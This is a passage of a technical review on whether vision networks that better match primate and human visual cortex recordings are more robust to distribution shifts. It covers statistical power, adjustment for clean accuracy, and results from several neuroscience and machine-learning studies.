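The 38 networks included AlexNet, ResNets of several sizes, CORnet-S with and without the V1 front end, networks trained without labels, and networks trained on stylised or adversarial images. Their scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on naturalistic images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones. Five networks had no final classification layer, so the comparison with recognition accuracy covers the other 33.

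Ren and Bashivan report that neither neural score correlated significantly with accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-C. For clean ImageNet accuracy, the Spearman correlation had a p-value of 0.46 with the naturalistic score and 0.07 with the synthetic score. With 33 networks, these p-values correspond to absolute coefficients of about 0.13 and 0.32. Ren and Bashivan describe the correlation with the synthetic score as a positive trend.

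They also tested whether networks that lose more accuracy on unusual images than on ordinary photographs lose more neural predictivity on synthetic images than on naturalistic ones. These two losses were not correlated either.

### What can 33 models detect?

A non-significant correlation is weak evidence of no relation when there are few models. The usual test converts a correlation r across n models into a t value:

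t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 33 models, a correlation must be at least 0.34 in either direction to reach p < 0.05 (|t| > 2.04). All the coefficients that Ren and Bashivan found not significant must therefore lie between about −0.34 and 0.34.

The true correlation has to be higher than 0.34 for a study of 33 models to detect it reliably, because the coefficient varies from one sample of models to another. If the true value were exactly 0.34, about half of such studies would find no significant correlation. The standard calculation uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.183 here. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true z must be 2.80 standard errors above zero, or 0.51, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

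| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 155 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 594 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With 33 models, a study would have only about a 40% chance of finding a true correlation of 0.3 significant, and it would need about 85 models for an 80% chance. The coefficient of 0.32 for the synthetic score and clean accuracy has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.60. Ren and Bashivan's results fit poorly with a strong relation but are consistent with a moderate one.

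The calculation also treats the networks as independent, but 21 of the 33 are versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training or in small details. If the 33 networks carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the threshold for significance would rise to 0.44 and the correlation needed for 80% power would rise to 0.59.

### Adversarial training in the same population

In the same population, neural predictivity did correlate with adversarial robustness. Ren and Bashivan attacked the networks with PGD at several strengths and averaged the accuracies. Networks with higher average accuracy under attack had significantly higher neural predictivity on naturalistic images, mainly because of the weaker attacks, but there was no significant correlation on synthetic images. The relation on naturalistic images is in the same direction as the V1 results of Kong and colleagues and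 the much weaker relation that Hoak and colleagues found across 144 models.

Since 33 networks were enough to detect one kind of relation, it is somewhat less likely that the relation with corruptions and drawings is equally strong and went unnoticed. But finding one correlation significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ. Ren and Bashivan would have to test the difference directly, and with 33 networks they could detect only a large one.

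The correlation was missing on synthetic images, even though the five networks with the highest synthetic scores, out of all 38, had been adversarially trained. The size of the perturbations used in training probably explains this. As that size increased, neural predictivity first rose and then fell, even though networks trained on larger perturbations resist larger attacks. A rank correlation can entirely miss a rise and fall like this.

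Twelve of the 33 networks were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Including them could also hide a positive relation, among the other 21, between neural scores and accuracy on corrupted and redrawn images. Adversarial training can raise neural scores while lowering accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, as it did in the 2020 study of the V1 front end.

Suppose that V4 score and accuracy on corrupted images correlate at 0.4 within the adversarially trained group, and also at 0.4 among the other 21 networks. Suppose too that the adversarially trained group has an average V4 score one standard deviation higher and an average accuracy one standard deviation lower. The groups make up 36% and 64% of the population, so the difference between them subtracts 0.36 × 0.64, or 0.23, from the covariance and adds the same amount to each variance:

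r = (0.4 − 0.23) / (1 + 0.23) = 0.14

A study of 33 networks would almost certainly report this as no relation. The real difference between the groups may be smaller, since some of the twelve networks were trained on such tiny perturbations that these networks probably differ little from a standard ResNet-50. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would answer the question, though with even less statistical power.

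### Other differences between the networks

Changing the training data can also raise one score and lower the other. Ren and Bashivan compared networks of the same architecture trained on different datasets. The version trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images predicted V4 better, on both kinds of image, than versions trained on 400 million captioned internet pictures or 3.5 billion Instagram images. But *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* notes that much larger training sets tend to improve accuracy on line drawings, silhouettes and similar images. A group of models that includes such networks will therefore have some with high robustness and unremarkable V4 scores.

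Greater depth and width had a more favourable effect. Going from 18 to 50 layers clearly raised a ResNet's neural predictivity on both kinds of image, and going to 101 raised it a little more. Doubling the units per layer in ResNet-50 also raised it. Deeper ResNets usually classify images better too, so differences in depth raise the correlation. The correlation across all the networks depends on how many differ in size, how many in training data and how many in adversarial training.

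The naturalistic score may also be too easy to reach. Ren and Bashivan tested ResNet-50 layer by layer and found that, on naturalistic images, the first layer they tested predicted many neurons almost as well as the best layer. For many neurons, later layers had a clear advantage only on the synthetic images. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which are not enough to recognise a chair in a painting. A high V4 score on naturalistic images therefore does not require the more complex features that recognition depends on.

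Networks with nearly equal scores can also make different predictions. Ren and Bashivan took groups of five fitted models whose scores for the same neuron differed by at most 2%, correlated their predictions image by image, and found that the correlations varied widely. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the naturalistic score by 3.3% above the best single network, so the networks can't all have made the same errors. Two networks can therefore have the same neural score for different reasons, and only one of them may have features that carry over to drawings.

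### A larger population, with IT recordings

Many neurons in IT respond to whole objects, so it is a more natural place than V4 to look for a link with redrawn objects. In *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better*, Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues (2024) first checked whether IT activity contains the information needed to recognise objects in new styles. They recorded from IT in two macaques and trained a linear decoder, which classifies objects using weighted sums of the neurons' responses, on naturalistic images of ten kinds of object. The decoder could also classify the monkeys' IT responses to other image styles without further training.

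The recordings covered too few sites for the decoder to match human accuracy. The researchers extrapolated from smaller samples and estimated that about 800 recording sites and 1,000 training images would be enough. This estimate is preliminary, and it excludes styles for which they had no human data or for which the extrapolation had overestimated performance.

They then gave 155 models from Brain-Score the same test. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on the activity of the layer assigned to IT, using only naturalistic images, and measured its accuracy on images in twelve other styles. Each decision was between two objects, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy correlated with the models' IT predictivity at r = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.58 if the models are treated as independent.

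Accuracy rose only slightly with the IT score, however. Gusti Bagus and colleagues fitted the curve y = 0.51e^(0.26x), where x is the IT score and y the accuracy. On this curve, accuracy rises only from 52% to 60% as the IT score goes from 0.1 to 0.6, about the full range in their plot. Most of the models therefore did little better than chance on the new styles. The IT score accounts for about a fifth of the variance in accuracy.

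This measure also differs from accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Those tests use the network's own output layer and hundreds of categories, but here a new linear classifier uses one intermediate layer to choose between two objects. The twelve styles include cartoons, paintings, sketches, mosaics, silhouettes and outlines, but also colour and greyscale photographs. The classifier was not trained on photographs, but most of the networks had been. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how well a network handles ordinary pictures.

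The result may be compatible with Ren and Bashivan's. If the true correlation with V4 scores were also 0.46, a study of 33 models would fail to find a significant correlation about 22% of the time. In the smaller study, a coefficient above about 0.1 would not differ significantly from 0.46. The two studies also used different brain areas, models and recognition tests, so nobody can tell from them alone whether IT scores correlate more strongly with robustness than V4 scores do.

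### 594 models and human brain scans

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise correlations between brain alignment and performance under natural distribution shifts. The study compared 594 pretrained vision models from timm, a public library, with functional MRI scans of four people who had viewed thousands of photographs. Its measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), resembles RSA and also uses no fitted mapping.

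Shen and colleagues divided the cortex into 180 regions and averaged each model's alignment over the best-matching 5% (nine regions). They used layers about three quarters of the way through each model. The resulting score is not neural predictivity in the usual sense, and it gives no separate results for V1 or IT.

The table lists their results alongside those of the other two studies. All the coefficients are Spearman correlations except the one for the twelve image styles. The V4 values for clean ImageNet are calculated from the p-values, and the sign for naturalistic images is unknown.

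| Accuracy on | V4, naturalistic images (33 models) | V4, synthetic images (33 models) | IT (155 models) | Brain scans (594 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 0.13 in size, not significant | about 0.32, not significant | not tested | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) |
| ImageNetV2 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.45 (0.40 to 0.50) |
| ImageNet-R | not significant | not significant | not tested | 0.47 (0.42 to 0.52) |
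| ImageNet-A | not significant | not significant | not tested | 0.45 (0.40 to 0.50) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | not significant | not significant | not tested | 0.47 (0.42 to 0.52) |
| ImageNet-C | not significant | not significant | not tested | not tested |
| Twelve image styles | not tested | not tested | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.58) | not tested |

With 594 models, even the lower ends of the intervals are well above zero. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because many models in the library are closely related. When Shen and colleagues grouped models by their patterns of brain alignment, the groups differed mainly in architecture.

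The coefficients in the last column vary little. Brain alignment correlates with accuracy on drawings and renditions about as strongly as with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Shen and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 0.51 for ordinary ImageNet photographs limited to the 200 categories in ImageNet-R, and 0.52 for ImageNet-R itself. For ImageNet-A, the corresponding values were 0.51 and 0.46. If brain-like models had a particular advantage on shifted images, the correlations should be higher for the shifted sets than for the photographs, but they are about equal or lower.

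The ImageNetV2 result adds almost nothing to the one for clean ImageNet. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found that accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.99 in models trained without labels. If the same held for the 594 models, whose brain alignment had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with ImageNet accuracy, the correlation with ImageNetV2 accuracy would have to lie between about 0.41 and 0.64. It was 0.52. Accuracy on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A correlated with clean accuracy at only about 0.6 in the models trained without labels, so brain alignment has more scope to predict accuracy on these sets independently of clean accuracy. Testing whether it does requires adjusting for clean accuracy, as *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* did in a study of 70 models.

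### The gap for corrupted images

No one appears to have published a correlation between V1 or IT scores and accuracy on ImageNet-C across a large population of models. The same is true of V1 and macaque IT scores with ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, and of Brain-Score's behavioral average with all three image sets. Researchers could fill part of this gap using Brain-Score's public table, whose engineering columns include accuracy on images with reduced contrast and other distortions. Hoak and colleagues correlated these columns with adversarial accuracy, but not with the neural columns.

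Even so, some researchers treat the link with corruption robustness as established. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) cites five earlier works for a positive correlation between brain similarity and robustness to corruptions, but its own results offer little support. The researchers froze the networks' components modelled on V1, retrained the final classifier on small photographs, and tested the networks on corrupted versions. Only one component, which scales units' responses according to the activity of other units, improved overall accuracy, from 27.8% to 28.3%. Its largest reported gain was 1.3 percentage points, on pixelated images.

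Berrios and Deza's transformer with both adversarial and rotation training had the highest V4 score on Brain-Score at the time. They expected it to do well on ImageNet-C too, but it did not, and they called the result puzzling. Its accuracy on clean images was almost ten points lower than that of the same transformer with standard training, which is probably part of the reason, since a network that makes more mistakes on clean images starts at a disadvantage on corrupted ones. The result shows that a high V4 score does not guarantee corruption robustness, but one model is not enough to establish how the two are related across models.

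*Model metamers* reports a result across a set of models for ImageNet-C, but its measure is based on human perception instead of neural recordings. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a network as a natural image does, though it may look like noise to a person. If people can recognise the object in a network's metamers, the network probably ignores much the same details as people do.

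The correlation between metamer recognisability and ImageNet-C accuracy was −0.16 (p = 0.227). It was −0.17 (p = 0.215) for a second benchmark, which includes line drawings, silhouettes and filtered photographs. These values imply that just under 60 models were compared and that the 95% confidence interval for the ImageNet-C correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.10. Unlike Ren and Bashivan's results, these make even a moderate positive correlation unlikely, at least for this measure of similarity to human vision.

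## How much of the relation is explained by clean accuracy?

Clean accuracy probably accounts for more than half of the correlation that Shen and colleagues found between brain alignment and accuracy on renditions, sketches and difficult photographs. Networks that recognise ordinary photographs well usually do better on unusual images too, and the more accurate networks in that collection also had higher brain alignment. Brain alignment and accuracy on unusual images would therefore rise together even if brain-like features did not improve robustness. In other collections, the most accurate networks have lower neural scores, which can hide a positive relation between neural scores and robustness.

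### Clean and shifted accuracy rise together

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They estimated the normal relation between clean and shifted accuracy from only the 78 networks that had ordinary ImageNet training and no special method for improving robustness. A straight line through these networks explained almost all the variance in ImageNetV2 accuracy (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and 95% of the variance in ObjectNet accuracy. Newer architectures usually did better on shifted images by about as much as their clean accuracy predicted.

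In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for ImageNetV2 in 219 models (R² = 0.996) and for several other datasets. Their largest experiments compared over 1,000 CIFAR-10 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images moved it along the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on shifted images.

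They also offer a simple theory of why the line appears. In it, two classes of images are two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes the distance between them and their spread. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the movement hardly matters. The changes in distance and spread do matter, but they affect every classifier in the same proportion.

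The proportion applies on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal curve's area lies. If the shift multiplies this number by 0.7, a classifier with 84.1% clean accuracy (one standard deviation) falls to 75.8% and one with 97.7% (two standard deviations) falls to 91.9%, so their order stays the same.

### Where the line breaks

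The theory fails if someone chooses the direction of the shift to hurt a particular classifier, as in an adversarial attack. It can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues found a poor fit when they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44). The fit was good when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images (R² = 0.93) and when they added simulated fog instead (R² = 0.990).

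The relation between clean accuracy and accuracy on each corruption was closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. But Taori and colleagues found several networks that were far more accurate on corrupted images than the linear relation predicted, mostly because their developers had trained them to handle corruption. Clean accuracy therefore explains accuracy on corrupted images less completely than it explains accuracy on ImageNetV2.

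On some datasets, clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted images. In one collection of tumour images from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 correctly labelled images chosen so that better CIFAR-10 models do worse on them. Accuracy on this set falls by about 20 points as clean accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

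*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports further cases, some from language tasks, in which models with higher clean accuracy do worse on shifted data, and links them to severe shifts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal. A new dataset therefore may not follow the linear trend, but the fits measured for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet still hold.

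### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define a network's effective robustness as its accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its clean accuracy. They fit the line to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, because a straight line fitted to percentages could predict values below 0% or above 100%.

Take a network with 76% clean accuracy and a baseline with slope 1 and intercept −1.5:

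- The clean log-odds are ln(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.153.
- The expected log-odds on shifted images are 1 × 1.153 − 1.5 = −0.347.
- Converted back, the expected accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^0.347) = 41.4%.

If the network actually gets 45% of the shifted images right, its effective robustness is 3.6 percentage points. The same baseline gives these expectations for other networks:

| Clean accuracy (%) | Expected accuracy on shifted images (%) | Effective robustness of a network that scores 45% |
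|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25.1 | +19.9 |
| 76 | 41.4 | +3.6 |
| 85 | 55.8 | −10.8 |

High effective robustness doesn't always mean higher accuracy on shifted images. Taori and colleagues tested networks on sets of neighbouring video frames, counting a set as correct only if the network classified every frame correctly. On one of these tests, adversarially trained networks scored on average 6.7 points above what their clean accuracy predicted. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower than the same network without adversarial training, because their clean accuracy had fallen so far.

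Effective robustness is also not a single trait. Among the networks outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A neural score that predicts one of these kinds of robustness beyond clean accuracy may well fail to predict the others.

ImageNet-A needs a different baseline because networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while above that level each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50. A single line would fail to remove much of the effect of clean accuracy.

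### Clean accuracy and neural scores

The relation between clean accuracy and neural scores is much less stable. Kubilius and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet accuracy and the 2019 version of Brain-Score among networks below 70% accuracy, but no significant correlation above 70%. PNASNet, with 82.9% accuracy, ranked only 13th on Brain-Score.

The low end of their range included many small networks like AlexNet, which the researchers had saved at various stages of training. Part of the 0.90 therefore reflects how far training had progressed and is weak evidence about differences between finished networks.

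The missing correlation above 70% could partly come from the narrow range of accuracies there. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, but accuracy varies only k times as much, a correlation r becomes:

r′ = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

With r = 0.90 and one fifth of the original spread (k = 0.2), the correlation drops to 0.38, which would probably not be significant in a sample of 20 networks. Kubilius and colleagues also raise the possibility that some training techniques used for the most accurate networks barely change ImageNet accuracy but make the networks' features less useful for other tasks. For this reason, they limit their conclusions to the particular trained networks.

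A narrow range can weaken a positive correlation but can't turn it into a real decline. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported such a decline for IT in 104 networks on three sets of recordings from Brain-Score, and again in 135 networks on recordings that Brain-Score did not use.

The additional recordings came from two monkeys, who each saw only 14 images. The monkeys looked at different points in each image, so the researchers could map which parts made the neurons respond. They fitted the networks to these maps and tested them on an image left out of the fit. The electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no face category. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result. The three Brain-Score datasets show a similar pattern, which makes it less likely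 that face selectivity explains the whole decline.

Their claim is mainly about the upper edge of the plot, the best neural score that any network reaches at a given accuracy. This edge can fall while the average changes little. In one of their examples, ConvNeXt-tiny, at 74.3% accuracy, predicted the neurons as well as a much larger ResNet at 84.9%. That result fits a plateau just as well as a decline.

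An accurate network need not have a low neural score. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks both to classify ImageNet and to rely on the parts of each image that people had marked as important in an online game. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the others. The researchers conclude that the decline in neural scores comes mainly from the training methods and data behind recent gains in accuracy, and far less from the architectures.

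Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the analysis to hundreds of networks from the timm library. On Brain-Score's IT data, the best neural scores rose with accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the neural variance, and then fell. They also split the timm networks at a similar turning point in the recordings from the face-selective areas. Accuracy and training set size helped explain differences in neural fit below that point, but none of the design choices they tested did above it, including architecture, number of layers and training data.

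They saw similar reversals when they replaced ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on harder versions of the dataset. Among the most accurate networks, IT scores could therefore correlate negatively with accuracy on unusual images simply because IT scores fall and accuracy on unusual images rises as clean accuracy increases.

### Does the neural score fall or level off?

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) criticise earlier work for relying on networks that different groups trained in different ways, and for using accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They trained over 600 models themselves, varying the architecture, the number of weights and the number of training images, from one per category to the full dataset. The models learned to classify images from either ImageNet or EcoSet, a dataset of categories that matter to people.

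Neural scores levelled off and did not fall. Gokce and Schrimpf describe the rise with this curve, where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

Each tenfold increase in computation closes about 31% of the remaining gap to 0.48. The curve reaches 0.42 at C = 10⁶, and another tenfold increase adds less than 0.02. Networks from different architecture families also reached similar scores once they had enough training data.

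Both findings may be right. Gokce and Schrimpf's models all learned to classify images under similar conditions, while the most accurate networks in Linsley's studies were often trained with other methods and on internet-scale data. Those differences could lower the IT score even if scale alone does not. In either case, accuracy gains beyond a certain level improve the match to macaque neurons little or not at all.

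Shen and colleagues found instead that brain alignment kept rising with ImageNet accuracy even among the most accurate of 594 networks from timm, the library that Linsley, Feng and Serre also used. They computed their score from human brain scans without regression, and they correlated accuracy with alignment across the whole collection instead of following its upper edge. Whether the brain score rises or falls with accuracy therefore seems to depend on the score and the collection, so a study that adjusts for accuracy has to measure the relation in its own data.

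Some scores also leave little variation to explain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that, in almost all visual regions, linear regression from the best models predicts a person's brain scans about as well as regression from another person's scans, or better. Differences among these models' scores may be mostly noise, which lowers any correlation with robustness.

### Removing accuracy from a correlation

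A partial correlation removes the linear effect of clean accuracy from both scores. The researcher fits one line that predicts the neural score from accuracy and another that predicts robustness from accuracy. The partial correlation is the correlation between what the two lines leave unexplained. With N for the neural score, R for robustness and A for clean accuracy, it can be calculated directly from the three ordinary correlations:

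partial r = (r_NR − r_NA × r_RA) / √((1 − r_NA²) × (1 − r_RA²))

The product r_NA × r_RA is the correlation that accuracy alone would produce. Suppose the neural score correlates at 0.50 with robustness and at 0.50 with accuracy, and accuracy correlates at 0.90 with robustness. Accuracy alone would then produce 0.45 of the 0.50:

(0.50 − 0.45) / √(0.75 × 0.19) = 0.05 / 0.377 = 0.13

Now suppose that the collection contains many very accurate networks with poor neural scores, so that the neural score correlates at −0.40 with accuracy and at −0.30 with robustness. Accuracy alone would produce −0.36:

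(−0.30 + 0.36) / √(0.84 × 0.19) = 0.06 / 0.399 = 0.15

The raw correlation suggests that brain-like networks are less robust, but among networks of equal accuracy they are slightly more robust.

Shen and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation. They report Pearson correlations between brain alignment and accuracy of 0.52 for ImageNet-R, 0.46 for ImageNet-A, and 0.51 for ordinary photographs from the categories in either set. Their table does not include the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy, so the partial correlations below use several assumed values for it.

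| Assumed correlation between clean and shifted accuracy | Partial correlation, ImageNet-R | Partial correlation, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

At an assumed value of 0.6, clean accuracy alone would produce 0.31 of the 0.52 for ImageNet-R, or 59%. At 0.9, the share would be 88%. For ImageNet-A, the same two values give shares of 67% and almost 100%. The calculation uses untransformed percentages and single straight lines, an approach that suits ImageNet-A poorly.

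A correlation that remains after adjusting for clean accuracy can still have a cause other than brain-like features. Taori and colleagues report an adversarially trained network whose accuracy on ImageNet-R was 22.7 percentage points higher than predicted from its clean accuracy. Adversarial training also tends to raise neural scores, so a few networks like this could produce a positive partial correlation between neural scores and robustness.

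The partial correlation is also sensitive to small errors in the raw correlation. In the first example above, the formula divides by 0.377, which multiplies such errors by 2.6. If the raw correlation were 0.55 instead of 0.50, the partial correlation would double from 0.13 to 0.26. With 33 networks, a partial correlation of 0.13 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.46, so a study of that size would be unlikely to detect it.

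A straight line also can't remove the effect of accuracy from neural scores if the relation is curved, for example if scores rise with accuracy up to 70% and then level off or fall. A researcher could fit a curve instead, or compare only networks with nearly equal accuracy, though that leaves fewer networks in each comparison.

### Networks trained on other data

ImageNet accuracy is a fair baseline when all the networks learned from ImageNet, but it may not be when the comparison includes CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the internet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) argues that a single clean test set favours models trained on similar images. It proposes measuring clean accuracy on several test sets that together cover the training data of all the models, then using all of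 those accuracies to predict shifted accuracy. This usually predicted the shifted accuracy of CLIP and other models better than ImageNet accuracy alone did.

The content of CLIP's training data matters more than the number of images in lifting it above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites evidence that training on a random part of a dataset changes accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on differently filtered sets of images. The filtering clearly changed effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but hardly changed it on ordinary photographs. A network trained on many drawings will recognise more of them, whether or not its features resemble those of the brain.

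Training on more data does not always help. On ImageNetV2, of two networks trained on Google's collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above Taori and colleagues' line and the other was 0.23 points below it. On ImageNet-R, however, the best network with extra training data was 29.1 points above the line.

Robustness gains from training on huge internet collections can distort the correlation between robustness and neural scores. Ren and Bashivan found that networks trained on such collections predict V4 less well than the same architectures trained on ImageNet, so mixing the two types lowers the partial correlation. Adjusting for ImageNet accuracy does not remove this effect, so researchers would also need to adjust for training data or compare only networks trained on the same images.

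### Networks from the same families

The usual confidence intervals are too narrow when networks are closely related, and even unrelated networks can develop similar internal activity. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are more similar to one another in their internal activity, as are networks with higher brain alignment.

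Suppose that a collection of 594 networks consists of 99 families of six, and that family membership accounts for 70% of the variance in both the neural score and robustness, after adjusting for accuracy. The variance of the correlation is then larger by a factor of about:

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 3.45

The 594 networks are statistically equivalent to about 172 independent ones. A partial correlation of 0.13 would have a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.21 if all 594 were independent, but from about −0.02 to 0.28 with an effective sample of 172. A researcher can check for dependence within families by drawing whole families at random, instead of single networks, when estimating the uncertainty.

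### If brain-like features raise accuracy

Adjusting for clean accuracy may also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If brain-like features help a network recognise objects in general, they raise its clean accuracy, which in turn raises its accuracy on shifted images. The partial correlation excludes this indirect benefit. In the first worked example, the adjustment would reduce the correlation from 0.50 to 0.13 even if the benefit were real.

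This matters less to someone choosing between finished networks. Clean accuracy is easy to measure, and the partial correlation shows whether a neural score helps predict robustness beyond what accuracy predicts. For someone deciding whether to build brain-like features into a network, the gain in accuracy may be part of the benefit.

Shen and colleagues measured vision networks from the MixNet family at different points in training and found that brain alignment rose before accuracy did. They suggest that brain-like features may be a necessary step towards high performance. But this order does not establish a cause, since training could improve general visual features early and take longer to turn them into correct labels. The evidence also comes from one family of networks, whereas the question concerns differences between many.

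Adjusting for accuracy can also make brain-like features look harmful to robustness when they have no effect on it. Suppose brain-like features and larger training sets both raise accuracy, but only larger training sets improve robustness. Among networks with equal accuracy, the more brain-like ones will then tend to have had less training data, and so will be less robust. If the neural score and robustness each correlate at 0.6 with accuracy and not at all with each other, their partial correlation controlling for accuracy is −0.36 / 0.64, or −0.56.

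## Does the answer depend on the brain region and the images shown?

The answer probably depends on both the brain region and the images, and the images may matter more. The most direct evidence is a May 2026 conference poster by Bhavin Choksi and colleagues, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*. They used representational similarity analysis to compare 70 ImageNet-trained models with functional MRI scans of human V1, V2, V4 and IT, for natural and synthetic images. They correlated the resulting alignment scores with effective robustness (accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy predicts) on several test sets.

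Alignment with V1 and V2 correlated with robustness to texture-based shifts, regardless of which kind of image people saw in the scanner. Alignment with V4 and IT correlated with robustness only when people saw synthetic images.

The abstract gives no coefficients and does not identify the scans or the robustness test sets, and no full paper appears to have followed. It also does not define "texture-based", though drawings and stylised photographs are likely examples. With 70 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.24 to be significant. If IT alignment correlated with robustness at 0.30 for synthetic images and 0.15 for natural ones, only the first correlation would be significant, but the difference between them would not be (p ≈ 0.2, if the two alignment scores correlate at 0.5). Choksi and colleagues do not mention testing for such a difference.

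Gusti Bagus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between IT predictivity and accuracy on new image styles. The natural-image result for IT doesn't contradict this, because they did not adjust for clean accuracy, whereas effective robustness does.

### Natural images may not separate the models

Many models may fit IT about equally well on natural images, so that the differences between their scores are mostly noise. If the true correlation with robustness is 0.4, but only 20% of the variance in IT scores reflects real differences between models, the expected measured correlation is 0.4 × √0.20 = 0.18, too low to be significant with 70 models. If synthetic images raised that share to 80%, the expected measured correlation would be 0.36.

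*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* offers some support for the idea that the answer depends on the images shown. The study used networks to predict human brain scans from higher visual areas. All the models predicted responses to new natural images well, and their accuracies had a normalised variance of only 0.002. The models differed far more in how much tiny image changes altered their predictions (normalised variance 0.025). But this second measure doesn't use new brain recordings, so it can't show which model is right about the brain.

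*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an adversarially trained network with a standard ResNet that predicted macaque IT responses to natural images about as well. The researchers used each network to alter images to raise or lower a neuron's firing by set amounts, then showed the altered images to the same monkey the next day. Firing followed the adversarially trained network's predictions closely and the standard network's much less. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) also reports that networks with equal predictivity can differ in which small image changes affect their predictions, and that robust networks match the brain better in this respect.

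*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public set of scans for this comparison. Eight people who had already viewed thousands of photographs for the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) returned to view 284 synthetic images. These included 112 striped spirals, 64 patches of coloured noise, 40 single words, and a few altered scenes and line drawings. The researchers fitted regressions on the photographs and tested them on both photographs and synthetic images. The table shows the largest gaps anywhere in the visual cortex, as percentages of the explainable variance.

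| Networks compared | Better on natural images | Largest gap, natural | Better on synthetic images | Largest gap, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and a vision transformer | AlexNet in early areas, transformer in higher areas | 10% | Transformer in both | 25% |
| ResNet-50 trained with and without labels | Without labels in early areas, with labels in higher areas | 5% | Without labels in both | 10% |

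The better network in each pair depended on the brain region when the images were natural, but not when they were synthetic. Two pairs of networks are too few to establish a rule, but a regional difference found with natural images clearly does not always hold for other images.

Part of the larger gap could come from the regression, because weights fitted to photographs may transfer badly to unusual images, and more so for one network than another. *DNN-based encoding models for the visual cortex fail to generalize* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of failure for regressions that predict macaque IT neurons. RSA has no fitted weights, so Gifford and colleagues' result supports the explanation for Choksi's finding only indirectly.

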